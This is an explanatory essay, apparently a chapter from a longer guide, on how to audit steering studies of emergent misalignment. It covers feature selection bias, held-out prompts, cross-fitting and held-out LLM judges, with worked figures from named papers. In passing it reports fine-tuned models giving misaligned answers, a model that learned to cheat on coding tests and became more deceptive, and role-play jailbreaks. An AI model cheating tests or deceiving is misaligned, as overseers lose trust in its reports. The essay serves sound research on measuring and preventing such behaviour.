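The models that took no part in the ranking provide new evidence. A feature that rose after any fine-tuning could have ranked tenth, but it wouldn't have separated the models trained on wrong answers from those trained on correct ones. Leaving out the nine models used for the ranking leaves eight trained on subtly wrong answers and nine trained on correct ones. There are 24,310 ways to pick which eight of the 17 models have the highest values, so an irrelevant feature would rank all eight wrong-answer models above the others by chance about once in 24,310 tries. This figure is rough, since all the models descend from GPT-4o and those for the same subject learned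 from related data. But the researchers singled out feature #10 for its steering effect, so they weren't picking the best separator out of 1,000.

It is less clear how well the feature would do on other kinds of fine-tuning. The group limit their claim to the models they analysed, and some of their other experiments don't fit the pattern. GPT-4o fine-tuned on human-written text sometimes became incoherent and somewhat misaligned, but feature #10 showed little activity. A version that had learned to cheat on coding tests had a misalignment score of 0%, yet the feature's activity rose.

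The group think the first case is a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment. They treat the second as a possible early warning, and there is some evidence for this. The cheating model was more deceptive on other tests, and when they mixed wrong answers into otherwise correct training data, the feature rose at 5% wrong answers, well before the misalignment score did. Both explanations are plausible, but if every miss counts as a different phenomenon and every false alarm as an early warning, no result could count against the detector. A fair test would require the group to fix the threshold and the definition of misalignment before looking at new models.

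### What the study's other evidence covers

Suppression is the most useful of the additional results. It comes from new answers by different models, and if it played no part in choosing the features, the winner's curse didn't inflate it directly. But it uses the same prompts and judge. A judge that mistook melodrama for malice would give higher grades when steering added melodrama and lower grades when steering removed it, so an effect in both directions doesn't rule out this kind of error.

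The manual checks help with that. For every model they called misaligned, Wang and colleagues read a sample of the high-scoring answers and confirmed that most were misaligned. If steering brings such a model's score close to zero, as it did for the one fine-tuned on insecure code, real malice must have disappeared, unless the judge had started to overlook it. OpenAI reports that steering suppressed malice less completely in the model fine-tuned on bad legal advice. The 57% comes from steering the original model towards malice, and it isn't clear that the manual checks covered that case. The people who read the sampled answers also knew that the judge had given them high scores.

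OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, searched the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen the most after fine-tuning and selected the ten that best suppressed misalignment. Many of the best suppressors had only a limited ability to cause misalignment in the original model. OpenAI concluded that these features protect against misalignment without causing it. That may be right, but selection alone would produce some of the same asymmetry, because luck inflates the effect used to choose the features and not the other effect. In the original study, the effect not used for selection, suppression, was also strong, which luck in the selection can't easily explain.

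With nine fine-tuned models, the suppression is unlikely to be a quirk of one training set. All nine are versions of GPT-4o, though, so evidence about other models has to come from other studies. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% and returned misaligned models to almost their normal rates. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), by a group that had begun similar work on Llama and Qwen models before learning of OpenAI's, also describes features that are more active in misaligned models. These results support the general finding but don't confirm its size, since 62% is itself the highest of several results.

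The closest thing to a held-out test is a broader set of 179 prompts, which the group used to measure particular kinds of bad behaviour. Some of them overlap with the 44 prompts used to choose the features, but at least 135 must be new. With the toxic persona feature, the model made illegal recommendations in 54% of the relevant answers and gave factually wrong answers in 0%. So the effect extends to other questions and behaviours, and it looks more specific than a general breakdown of the model. But the group don't report results for the new prompts separately.

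They also tested whether the first cut depended on the 44 prompts. In an appendix they call their own method "(unfairly) advantaged", because it starts with an evaluation that already brings out the bad behaviour. They therefore ranked the features again using 100 random examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets. The four features with the strongest effects came in between 45th and 73rd place, and eight of the ten were still in the first 1,000. The two that dropped out had scored only 9% and 6%. This answers the concern about the first cut well. The steering screen still used the 44 prompts, and the group acknowledge that they don't know how it would work without them. (*BLOCK-EM* (2026), a method for preventing emergent misalignment, takes over the same 44 prompts for selection only.)

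Finally, the group tested whether the feature's name fits, without using steering or the misalignment judge. They compared thousands of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, with ordinary requests. Feature #10 was more active on a jailbreak that asks the model to play a rule-breaking character than on an ordinary request in 96% of pairs. This is good evidence that the feature represents something like a transgressive character, but not evidence of how much misalignment it causes.

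### A table for auditing any study

The same audit works for other studies. It is best to fill in the two middle columns from the methods and appendices before looking at the results, and to write "not stated" where the researchers don't give the information. For Wang and colleagues, the table looks like this:

| Ingredient | Use in selection | Use in scoring | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The 44 prompts rank the features, screen them and set their strengths | The same 44 for the headline scores; 179 for particular behaviours, at least 135 of them new | The headline scores may partly reflect these 44 questions; the broader set is a partial check |
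| Completions | Answers from the original GPT-4o under steering | Not stated whether the charts use new answers; suppression uses answers from other models | If the answers are the same, luck in the sampling counts twice |
| Judge | GPT-4o grades the steered answers | GPT-4o again for the headline scores | Consistent grading errors carry over; manual checks limit this for the fine-tuned models |
| Rubric | Harmful jokes count as evil; ungraded answers get a replacement | The same rules | The score includes dark comedy and describes only the answers that get a grade |
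| Strength | 0.4 for the screening, then the highest with at most 10% incoherence | The same tuned strengths | The scores describe a hard push and may be lower at ordinary strengths |
| Model | Nine fine-tuned models rank the features; the original GPT-4o screens them | The original for causing misalignment, the same nine for suppression; the detection test adds 17 others | The results apply to GPT-4o; evidence for other models comes from other groups |

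## Keeping prompts and settings apart

When researchers use the same 44 prompts to choose features and to measure them, the simplest remedy is to split the prompts in two. The researchers make all their choices on one part, the selection set, and then measure the chosen features on the other, the held-out set. This works only if the held-out prompts really are new and the researchers finish making choices before they use them.

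### Fixing every setting first

Besides the features, researchers choose the layer, the steering strength, the number of features to keep and when to stop searching or training. If they choose any of these by its held-out score, the winner's curse inflates that score again, though by less.

Suppose a feature produces the behaviour in 20% of answers at each of ten strengths, so that the strength makes no difference. On 44 prompts, the standard error of a measured rate (its typical chance error) is

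$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{44}} = 0.060,$$

or 6.0 percentage points. The best of ten independent measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the group would report about 29%. In practice the errors at different strengths resemble each other, because the prompts are the same. With a correlation of 0.5 between them the group would report about 27%, which is still well above the truth.

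The stopping point is easy to overlook. A group that keeps revising its feature list until the held-out score looks good will tend to stop when chance has raised the score. The same is true of a group that trains a model and reports whichever checkpoint did best. The group should therefore write down the features, their number, the layer, the strength, the stopping rule and the rules for discarding answers before anyone runs the held-out prompts.

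Studies with a lot to tune often split their prompts into three parts instead of two. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, looked for the directions that make a model add or drop a negation when it translates. They wrote 350 pairs of sentences in each of four languages, with each pair differing only in a word such as "not". They computed steering directions on 150 pairs, chose the layer, token position, strength and SAE feature on another 100, and reported results on the last 100. This let them revise their choices on the second set as often as they liked without using the last 100 pairs. A single feature in Gemma 3 4B, chosen using only English sentences, added or removed the negation in at least 91% of test cases in all four languages.

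### Near-duplicates and repeated looks

A random split doesn't help much if the list contains the same question in different words. For example, "I need money fast, any ideas?" might be in the selection set and "How can I get cash quickly?" in the held-out set. A feature that scores well on one by chance will probably score well on the other, which inflates its held-out score too. In the earlier example, the best of 1,000 useless features showed the behaviour in 18% of answers when its true rate was 5%. If half of the held-out prompts were paraphrases that reproduced the original outcomes, the feature would score about 12% on the held-out set, more than twice its true rate.

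The remedy is to group prompts that share a topic or template, and to use each whole group for either selection or scoring. Nguyen and colleagues grouped sentences by predicate, so "We will not finish the chapter tonight" has to be in the same part of their data as any other sentence about finishing something.

Software can help find the families. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a similar problem in *UNMASK* with surface patterns that text classifiers use as shortcuts, such as the word "never". They deleted exact copies and then compared the patterns' descriptions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. In a later pass, they merged two patterns only if both also matched mostly the same texts. For prompts, embeddings can find likely paraphrases, and a person can read the closest pairs and decide whether they belong to the same family.

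Testing repeatedly on the held-out set biases the score in a different way. Suppose a group tests a feature list on 100 held-out prompts, finds the result disappointing, changes the list and tests again. After ten rounds, it reports the best result. If every version has a true rate of 20%, each result has a standard error of 4.0 points, and the best of ten averages about 26% if the results are independent. The group has used the held-out set as a second selection set, so it needs new prompts, or it should at least report all ten results.

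### A study with separate prompts

*BLOCK-EM*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used separate prompts for its search and its results. Its two researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning instead of steering it away afterwards. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of wrong financial advice, and the model then gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. They wanted a model that still gave the wrong financial advice, as its training intended, but behaved normally elsewhere, which is a strict requirement because the two goals conflict.

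They used the 44 prompts of the persona-features study as their core prompts, and carried out all three selection steps on them.

1. They compared the activations of the original and the misaligned model, using an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32. They kept the 250 features that had risen the most and the 250 that had fallen the most.
2. They steered the original model towards each change at a strength of 0.7, and the misaligned model away from it at 0.4, on the same scale as in the persona-features study. The score was the misalignment caused in the original model plus the misalignment removed from the other. They shortlisted up to 40 features of each kind.
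3. They tried strengths up to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 (and up to 1.5 for a few promising features) and took the highest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. From the features that both caused and removed some misalignment, they kept the 20 that removed the most.

They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on these 20 features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$$

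$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big)^2\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary training error. $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that had risen in the misaligned model, $K^-$ contains those that had fallen, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the tokens of the training answers. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 2 in the original model and 3 in the model being trained, it adds $(3-2)^2 = 1$ to the penalty at that token. If its activation in the model being trained is 1.5 instead, it adds nothing. $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

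The results come from 29 other prompts, taken from the public files of the persona-features study and of Betley and colleagues. They cover subjects including creative writing, factual deception, power-seeking and illegal recommendations. A program checked that none overlapped with the core prompts, but it looked for identical text and would miss a paraphrase. The two sets also come from the same sources.

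Without the penalty, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to the final prompts 40% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. At $\lambda = 10^3$, the rate fell to 21% with negligible incoherence. At $\lambda = 10^5$, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent, a category that included satirical and off-topic answers. These rates are averages over three training runs and two judges, only one of which was used in the search.

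Incoherent answers can't account for most of the fall in misalignment. Even if the 12% of answers that were incoherent would all otherwise have been misaligned, the misalignment rate would be about 15%, far below 40%. A variant that trained only the layers up to the penalised one reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%, while incoherence barely changed.

The small number of final prompts is a bigger weakness. If the model's answers to any one prompt mostly agree with each other, a rate of 40% on 29 prompts has a standard error of about 9 points. The spread between training runs doesn't include this error, since every run is tested on the same 29 prompts. The error is too small to explain a fall to 2.8%, but the 21% figure is only approximate.

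#### The gap between the two sets

The researchers also measured misalignment on the core prompts. Large penalties suppressed it more there than on the final prompts, though the trends were similar. The researchers plot this gap and attribute it to selection, but don't give a figure for it.

Such a gap is useful but can have several causes. Some of it may be luck, since the search favoured features that happened to suit the 44 core prompts. The features may also really work better on the kinds of misbehaviour that the core prompts cover, which limits how widely the result applies but isn't an error. One set of prompts may also be easier than the other. Results without the penalty help to check this last possibility, because the selected features don't affect them and any difference between the sets must come from the prompts.

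Randomly splitting a single pool of prompts would measure luck more cleanly, because the two halves would differ in subject and difficulty only by chance. Even then, the gap between the two results would miss some of the inflation described earlier. The researchers trained new models and collected new answers for both sets, so lucky answers from the steering search weren't counted again in either result. The same judges also scored both sets, so a judging error would raise or lower both results without changing the gap.

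#### Comparisons and transfer

Penalising 20 random features in the same way didn't reduce misalignment. Random features are a fairly weak baseline, because most SAE features are inactive on any given text, and penalising an inactive feature changes little. A stronger baseline used the 20 features whose activation had shifted the most, chosen without any steering tests. It reduced misalignment only partly and did much worse than the full search, so the steering tests helped.

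The features also worked on training data other than the data used to find them. The researchers penalised the same 20 features from the financial model while fine-tuning on bad advice or code in six domains. With the penalty at $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93% on average relative to training without it. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model's performance on its intended task fell by 4%. Features found with a model trained on bad health advice also worked for financial advice.

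The split is weakest in the choice of $\lambda$, because the researchers varied it on the final prompts. They publish results for the whole range, so readers don't have to rely on one favourable setting, and the effect is large. They rightly compared 15 other feature sets on the core prompts, then tested two of them across the six domains on the final prompts. One, with 42 features, reduced misalignment by at least 95% and improved performance on the intended task, though the paper gives this improvement as 25% in one place and 40% in another. This result needs more caution because it is the best of three feature sets at many penalty strengths on the same 29 prompts.

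Choosing the number of features or the length of training could have caused the same problem. On the final prompts, misalignment fell as the number of penalised features rose from 1 to 20, with a sharp drop at around 13. If the researchers had chosen 13 because of this curve, they would have used the final prompts for selection as well as scoring. The main results are also for one epoch (one pass through the training data). After two epochs at $\lambda = 3{,}000$, under a slightly different training schedule, the model was misaligned on about 32% of the final prompts. The penalised features stayed suppressed, and the researchers think other features had come to produce the misalignment. The method's success therefore depends partly on when training stops.

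### Choosing the strength on half the instructions

BLOCK-EM keeps the choice of features separate from the results, but a study can apply the same idea to the steering strength alone. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares ways of making a model write about a given concept. (*Steering LLMs?* later improved on this benchmark's poor result for SAEs.) They took 500 concepts for each layer tested in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they drew ten ordinary instructions and had the model answer them at 14 strength settings, which they call steering factors.

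A language-model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer that includes the concept perfectly in fluent English but ignores the instruction gets 0, where an ordinary average would have given it 1.33. The formula therefore punishes steering that makes the model talk about nothing but the concept.

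For each concept and method, AxBench picked the steering factor with the best score on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. This keeps the choice of factor from inflating the reported score. Suppose that at every factor, an SAE feature produces an answer that scores 1.5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 0.15. If the results at the 14 factors are independent, the best factor averages 0.54 on the five instructions used to choose it and 0.15 on the other five.

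On average, SAEs scored 0.165, and the best steering method, which learns its direction from labelled examples, scored 0.543. Asking the model in a prompt to include the concept scored 0.894. Prompting has no factor to tune, so Wu and colleagues scored one answer per instruction. If they had reported each steering method's best factor on the same instructions used to choose it, the comparison would have been misleading, because every steering method would have had 14 chances to score high by luck and prompting only one.

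Splitting the prompts does not correct the judge's errors, because the same judge scores both halves. If this judge gave full marks for a concept whenever an answer named it, even in passing, a strength at which the model names the concept in every answer would score best on both halves.

With only five instructions, the score for any single concept is mostly noise, although the average over 500 concepts can be precise. The small sample also means that the chosen factor will often not be the best one, so the benchmark measures a steering method together with a rough way of tuning it.

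### Cross-fitting

Under a plain split, the prompts that choose the features contribute nothing to the reported score. Cross-fitting uses them for both purposes without letting any prompt score a feature that it helped to choose. A study divides its prompts into halves A and B, runs the whole search on A and scores the winner on B. It then runs the search again on B, scores that winner on A, and averages the two results:

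$$\hat\theta_{\text{CF}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat\theta_{A \to B} + \hat\theta_{B \to A}\big)$$

For example, the search on A might pick feature 17, which produces the behaviour in 24% of answers on B. The search on B might pick feature 402, which produces it in 18% of answers on A. The cross-fitted result is the average of the two, 21%.

This result estimates how well a search on half the prompts does on average, not the effect of feature 17 or feature 402. If both searches pick the same feature, the result does describe that feature, and the agreement is good evidence that the choice wasn't luck. If they pick different features, a single split is better for reporting the effect of one named feature.

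The table gives the precision of the two methods for a behaviour that occurs in 20% of steered answers and almost never without steering. The calculations assume one answer per prompt and use a 95% margin of 1.96 standard errors.

| Prompts in total | Prompts that score under a single split | Margin, single split | Margin, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 22 | ±16.7 points | ±11.8 points |
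| 100 | 50 | ±11.1 points | ±7.8 points |
| 200 | 100 | ±7.8 points | ±5.5 points |

With 44 prompts, a single split can hardly distinguish 20% from 5%. Cross-fitting's margins equal those from scoring on all the prompts, but they are somewhat too narrow. In Berman and colleagues' simulations with two treatments, both methods brought the bias for the selected treatment close to zero. But when the treatments were equally good and the samples were small, cross-fitting's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, while the single split's intervals were about right. The single split's intervals also fell short in small samples when outcomes were yes-or-no, as most steering scores are.

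Both methods choose worse features than a search on all the prompts would. If two features have true rates of 20% and 35% and their results are independent, a search picks the weaker one about 5% of the time with 44 prompts and about 13% of the time with 22.

Steering studies can often avoid this compromise, because searching takes far more answers than scoring. Screening 1,000 features on 44 prompts takes 44,000 answers. Scoring the ten winners on 400 new prompts takes only 4,000 more and reduces the margin to ±3.9 points. A group that can write or collect more prompts should keep its whole selection set and add a large held-out set. Cross-fitting is worth the second search mainly when prompts are scarce, for example because experts have to write each one.

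### How new the test is

Held-out tests differ in how much they change. From weakest to strongest:

1. New samples. The model answers the selection prompts again. This removes only the luck of the sampling.
2. New prompts. The model answers different questions of the same kind. This also removes the luck of which prompts the study used.
3. A new domain. The subject, language or style of text changes. This tests whether the effect extends beyond the kind of prompt used in the search.
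4. A new model. This tests whether the finding depends on one network's training.

A weaker test can miss differences that a stronger one reveals. Nguyen and colleagues also tested their chosen features, without selecting again, on four new languages and on longer, more natural sentences from a standard translation test. On new simple sentences like the originals, the Gemma feature added a negation to 95% of the Chinese examples and the Llama feature to 90%. On the natural sentences, the rate was 94% for the Gemma feature but only 63% for the Llama feature. They had also changed the grading method and steered only the main clause, but the Gemma feature's rate barely fell under the same changes, so these can't fully explain the Llama feature's drop.

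It also matters whether the training data or the prompts are new. *BLOCK-EM* uses different training data for each of its six domains but tests all the resulting models on the same 29 prompts. Its results are good evidence that the 20 features matter for several kinds of fine-tuning, but testing six domains is no better than testing one for showing that the result holds for other prompts.

A feature belongs to one SAE in one model, so researchers usually can't carry it over to another. The same researchers also tested a smaller Llama model and Qwen 2.5 7B, using a different SAE and running a new search for each. Misalignment again fell substantially. This supports their search procedure and the idea of penalising a few features, but it provides no new evidence about the original 20.

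## Choosing a judge that took no part in selection

If the same judge grades every answer in a study, any mistake it makes consistently will recur in every test, even when the features are tested on new prompts, domains and models. The remedy is a held-out judge, whose grades had no influence on which features, layers and strengths the researchers kept.

### How a search finds a judge's mistakes

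Among thousands of candidate features, some will probably make the model write text that the judge wrongly calls malicious, perhaps because of its wording or tone. Suppose the judge treats every threat as malicious, even a theatrical one. Steering with a pirate feature might make the model answer the question about boiling an egg with "Eight minutes, or ye walk the plank." The judge would rarely misclassify ordinary answers about eggs, but it could misclassify most of those written under steering with the pirate feature.

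A feature can also seem to raise malice just by making answers longer. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences and calls an answer malicious if it flags any sentence in it. A harmless answer then has a 4.9% chance of being called malicious if it has five sentences, and a 26% chance if it has 30. A feature that only lengthened answers from five sentences to 30 would seem to raise the rate of malicious answers by 21 percentage points.

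A judge can also make systematic errors in applying the rubric. If the rubric is meant to identify answers that recommend something harmful, the judge may give the same grade to answers that describe it to warn against it. A feature for safety warnings could then be listed as a malice feature.

### Panels that include the selection judge

Many studies use several judges for their final results, which helps less if one of them also chose the features. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, by Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), used such a panel. They wanted to make reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, switch to a particular strategy, such as going back to correct an earlier step or checking a result by a second method. They looked for features for five strategies in two models with about 8 billion parameters each.

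The first stage of their search, which they call SAE-Steering, used no judge and kept features whose direction makes the model more likely to write words typical of a strategy, such as "another" or "suppose". This reduced 65,536 features to 143 in one model and 357 in the other. They then steered with each remaining feature on 50 partly finished solutions to old competition problems. GPT-4o compared the steered continuation with the unsteered one and decided whether the strategy had become more prominent. They used the feature with the most successes for each strategy in the test.

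The test used 200 solutions to newer problems from the same mathematics competition, AIME, and 200 solutions to science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Three judges voted on each solution: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. So the judge that had chosen the features also cast one of the three votes on how well they worked. On average, steering succeeded in 76% of cases on AIME and 87% on GPQA, compared with 62% and 72% for the best competing method.

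A majority vote reduces the effect of one judge's errors but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the strategy has not become more prominent, GPT-4o wrongly labels it as more prominent, and each of the other two judges makes the same mistake 20% of the time, independently. The vote is wrong if at least one of those two judges is wrong, which happens in 1 − 0.8² = 36% of cases. If GPT-4o also made the mistake only 20% of the time, independently of the others, the vote would be wrong in about 10% of cases.

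Fang and colleagues also reported results without GPT-4o, counting a success only when both Gemini and DeepSeek marked one. The rates fell by 4 and 5 points, to 72% and 82%. Any case that both marked as a success was already a success under the majority vote, so the drops consist exactly of the cases in which GPT-4o and only one of the other two judges marked a success.

Some of this fall comes from the scoring rule, because requiring two judges to agree is stricter than requiring a majority of three. The three competing methods, which didn't go through this search, also lost 3 or 4 points on AIME and 3 on GPQA. At most a point or two of the fall is therefore specific to the features GPT-4o chose, and sampling error could account for that much. The lead over the best competing method stayed at 14 points on AIME and went from 15 to 13 on GPQA, so GPT-4o's double role as selector and judge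 seems to have had little effect here.

The check can't detect a mistake that all three judges make. They all used the same prompt, which suggests counting how often the strategy appears before and after steering. If all three had counted stock phrases as instances of the strategy, leaving out one judge would have changed little. But stock phrases probably don't explain most of the effect, because a competing method that simply raises the probability of the strategy's typical words succeeded in only 41% of cases on AIME and 49% on GPQA.

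*BLOCK-EM* uses separate prompts for selection and final evaluation, but one of its two final judges also took part in selection. Qwen2.5-72B was the only judge during the search for features, and the reported rates average its grades with those of Llama 3.3 70B. If Qwen underestimates misalignment in the final models by 10 points and Llama is accurate, the average is still 5 points too low.

The average alone limits what each judge's rate could have been. At the strongest penalty on the selected features, the average misalignment rate was 2.8%. Qwen's rate can't be below zero, so Llama's was at most 5.6%. Without the penalty, the average was 40%. If the penalty had not lowered Llama's rate, Llama would have judged under 6% of the unpenalised model's answers misaligned while Qwen judged over 74% misaligned, which is hard to believe of two judges with the same rubric. The strongest result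 therefore doesn't depend on the selection judge.

The result at the weaker penalty is less certain. The average there was 21%, which could mean 21% from both judges, or 12% from Qwen and 30% from Llama, the held-out judge. If both judges had put the unpenalised model at 40%, the misalignment rate from Llama would have fallen by about half in the first case and by only a quarter in the second. Publishing the two judges' rates separately would settle this without new measurements.

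### Judges from other model families

Leaving the selection judge out of scoring may not be enough, because language models resemble one another. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in judges that compare the outputs of different models.

The best-known problem is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output too highly. It is hard to measure because a strong model's output may really be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, factual questions and code, and found that much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was legitimate, because those answers were more often right. But when their own answers were wrong, strong models were more biased towards them than weaker models were towards theirs. Letting the judge reason at length before deciding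 reduced the bias.

Judge models also tend to favour models that are related or similar to them. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained small models on text written by a larger one, then had larger models judge the results. Each judge tended to favour small models trained on its own text or on text from a related model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found more generally that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy.

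In a steering study, the steered and unsteered answers usually come from the same model, so any constant bias the judge has towards that model cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. The bias doesn't cancel if steering changes how much the text resembles the judge's own. In the persona-features study, GPT-4o graded answers from GPT-4o. If it gives lower maliciousness scores to text that sounds like its own, a feature that only makes the answers sound less like GPT-4o would raise their scores.

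For a held-out judge, the errors that models share matter more than self-preference. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Errors were more alike if the models had the same developer or architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. The models good enough to serve as a held-out judge are therefore also the ones most likely to make the same mistakes. Exam questions are only indirect evidence about grading malice, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

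A small calculation shows how much it matters. Say the selection judge overrates the selected features by $b$ points. If the judges' errors have equal spread and a correlation of $\rho$, each other judge will overrate the same features by $\rho b$ on average. A panel of $k$ judges that includes the selection judge then overrates them by

$$\frac{b + (k-1)\rho b}{k}$$

For $b = 10$, this gives:

| Judges who produce the reported score | Overestimate if $\rho = 0$ | Overestimate if $\rho = 0.6$ |
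|---|---|---|
| Selection judge alone | 10 points | 10 points |
| Selection judge and one other | 5 points | 8 points |
| Selection judge and two others | 3.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Held-out judges only, any number | 0 points | 6 points |

Adding held-out judges doesn't help much if their errors are correlated with the selection judge's. A panel of ten gives less noisy grades than a single judge but has the same average bias. It is better to find one judge whose errors differ from the selection judge's than to add several whose errors are similar.

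The held-out judge should therefore come from a different developer than the selection judge, and preferably from a different developer than the model under study. *BLOCK-EM* meets the first condition but not the second, since it uses a Llama model as the held-out judge of other Llama models. When the researchers repeated the work on Qwen 2.5 7B, it was the selection judge that came from the same developer as the model under study. As with held-out prompts, researchers also need to choose the held-out judge before the search begins and not revise the feature list in response to its grades.

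### Measuring the gap between judges

Grading the same text again takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to generate anything new. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAE++* with models that take images as well as text. Their method groups an SAE's features into broader concepts, for example truck and jeep under vehicle. They steered with one group at a time while Qwen3-VL-4B described a photograph, and a judge decided whether the concept had appeared in the description (insertion) or disappeared from it (suppression). They drew ten groups at random and used 100 photographs for each.

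Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the descriptions first, and then three other judges graded them. The table gives the success rates when Zhao and colleagues steered with the target group and with random concepts.

| Judge | Insertion, target | Insertion, random | Difference | Suppression, target | Suppression, random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 10.8% | 57.0 | 40.5% | 12.4% | 28.1 |
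| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.4% | 12.1% | 58.3 | 43.6% | 14.5% | 29.1 |
| Nemotron 30B | 73.3% | 16.4% | 56.9 | 40.6% | 13.2% | 27.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 72.6% | 5.2% | 67.4 | 35.7% | 9.6% | 26.1 |

Nemotron was a more lenient judge than Opus. It found the target concept in 16.4% of descriptions after random steering, compared with 5.2% for Opus. The figures were similar without any steering, at 17.1% and 4.7%, so most of these descriptions probably already contained the concept, or something close to it. For insertion, the two judges' rates in the target column were almost identical, but subtracting the random column gives an effect about 10 points larger with Opus as the judge.

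All four judges confirm that steering works. But it is much easier to judge whether a description mentions a table than whether an answer is malicious, so the judges would probably agree less about malice. Also, because the groups were chosen at random rather than by a judge, the results show how far judges agree in general, but not whether a judge overrates the groups it selected.

To measure that, we need the same comparison for features that a judge did select. Let $S$ be the score from the selection judge and $H$ the score from a held-out judge on the same answers. The judge gap is

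$$G = (S_{\text{selected}} - H_{\text{selected}}) - (S_{\text{random}} - H_{\text{random}})$$

The first bracket is how much higher the selection judge scores the selected features than the other judge does. The second is the same gap for random features, and subtracting it removes any constant difference in leniency between the two judges.

For example, a study might grade 400 answers under steering with its selected features and 400 with random ones:

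| | Selected features | Random features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection judge | 40% | 6% | 34 points |
| Held-out judge | 29% | 4% | 25 points |
| First minus second | 11 points | 2 points | 9 points |

The judge gap is 9 points. The study should report the held-out judge's 25 points as the effect, and can give the gap as an estimate of how much the choice of judge added.

Both judges grade the same text, so only their disagreements contribute to the margin of error, which makes it smaller than one might expect. Suppose that for the selected features, 13% of answers are graded yes by the selection judge alone and 2% by the held-out judge alone. For random features, the figures are 3% and 1%. If the answers are independent, the gap has a 95% margin of about ±4 points.

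A gap of 9 points still doesn't prove that the search exploited the judge. If we treat Gemini 2.5 Flash as the selection judge in the *SAE++* table and Opus as the held-out one, the gap for insertion is 57.0 − 67.4 = −10.4 points, even though no selection took place. Two judges can also differ by a factor instead of a constant. A strict judge that gives half as many positive grades as the selection judge would put the selected features at 20% and the random ones at 3%, which would produce a gap of 17 points even if the search hadn't exploited the selection judge. It therefore helps to add a third group of answers that score about as high as the selected features but that the selection judge didn't choose, such as answers from a model fine-tuned to be malicious. If the two judges differ as much on those answers, the gap comes from how they grade in general.

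The researchers should also calculate the gap for each feature separately. An average gap of 9 points over ten features could mean 9 points for each, or 90 points for the pirate feature and zero for the other nine. In the second case, they should drop the pirate feature and needn't worry much about the others.

The more serious limitation is that the gap doesn't reveal errors that both judges make. In the calculation above with a correlation of 0.6, the selection judge overrated the selected features by 10 points and the held-out judge by 6, so the gap would be only 4. If their errors were identical, the gap would be zero and the result would look sound. A gap also doesn't show which judge is right, because the held-out judge may have missed subtle malice that the selection judge recognised. To find out, someone has to read the answers on which the judges disagree.

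### People as held-out judges

People make mistakes too, but probably fewer of the same ones as a language model, which makes them useful as held-out judges. They are slow and expensive, so studies usually have them grade a sample and report how well the language-model judge agrees with them.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) checks its judge against human labels on 191 generations. Humans agreed with 90% of the judge's decisions to mark an answer as showing the behaviour (a precision of 0.90), and the judge caught 98% of the answers that humans labelled as showing it (a recall of 0.98). These are good figures for a language-model judge, and reporting both is more informative than a single rate of agreement because they separate false alarms from misses.

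A judge with high overall precision and recall could still be badly wrong about one feature. Suppose 100 of 191 answers showed the behaviour. With a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.98, the judge would find 98 of them and wrongly mark about 11 others, so it would agree with people on 93% of all answers. If all 11 false alarms were among 19 answers from a pirate feature, the judge would be wrong about 58% of that feature's answers and almost perfect on the rest. A search favours this kind of feature, so errors are more likely to be concentrated in the winners than spread evenly.

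The sample therefore has to come from the selected features, with enough answers from each. Thirty per feature is a reasonable minimum, but if people find no false alarms among 30 answers that the judge marked as malicious, the true rate of false alarms for that feature could still be almost 10%. With 100 answers, the upper limit is about 3%.

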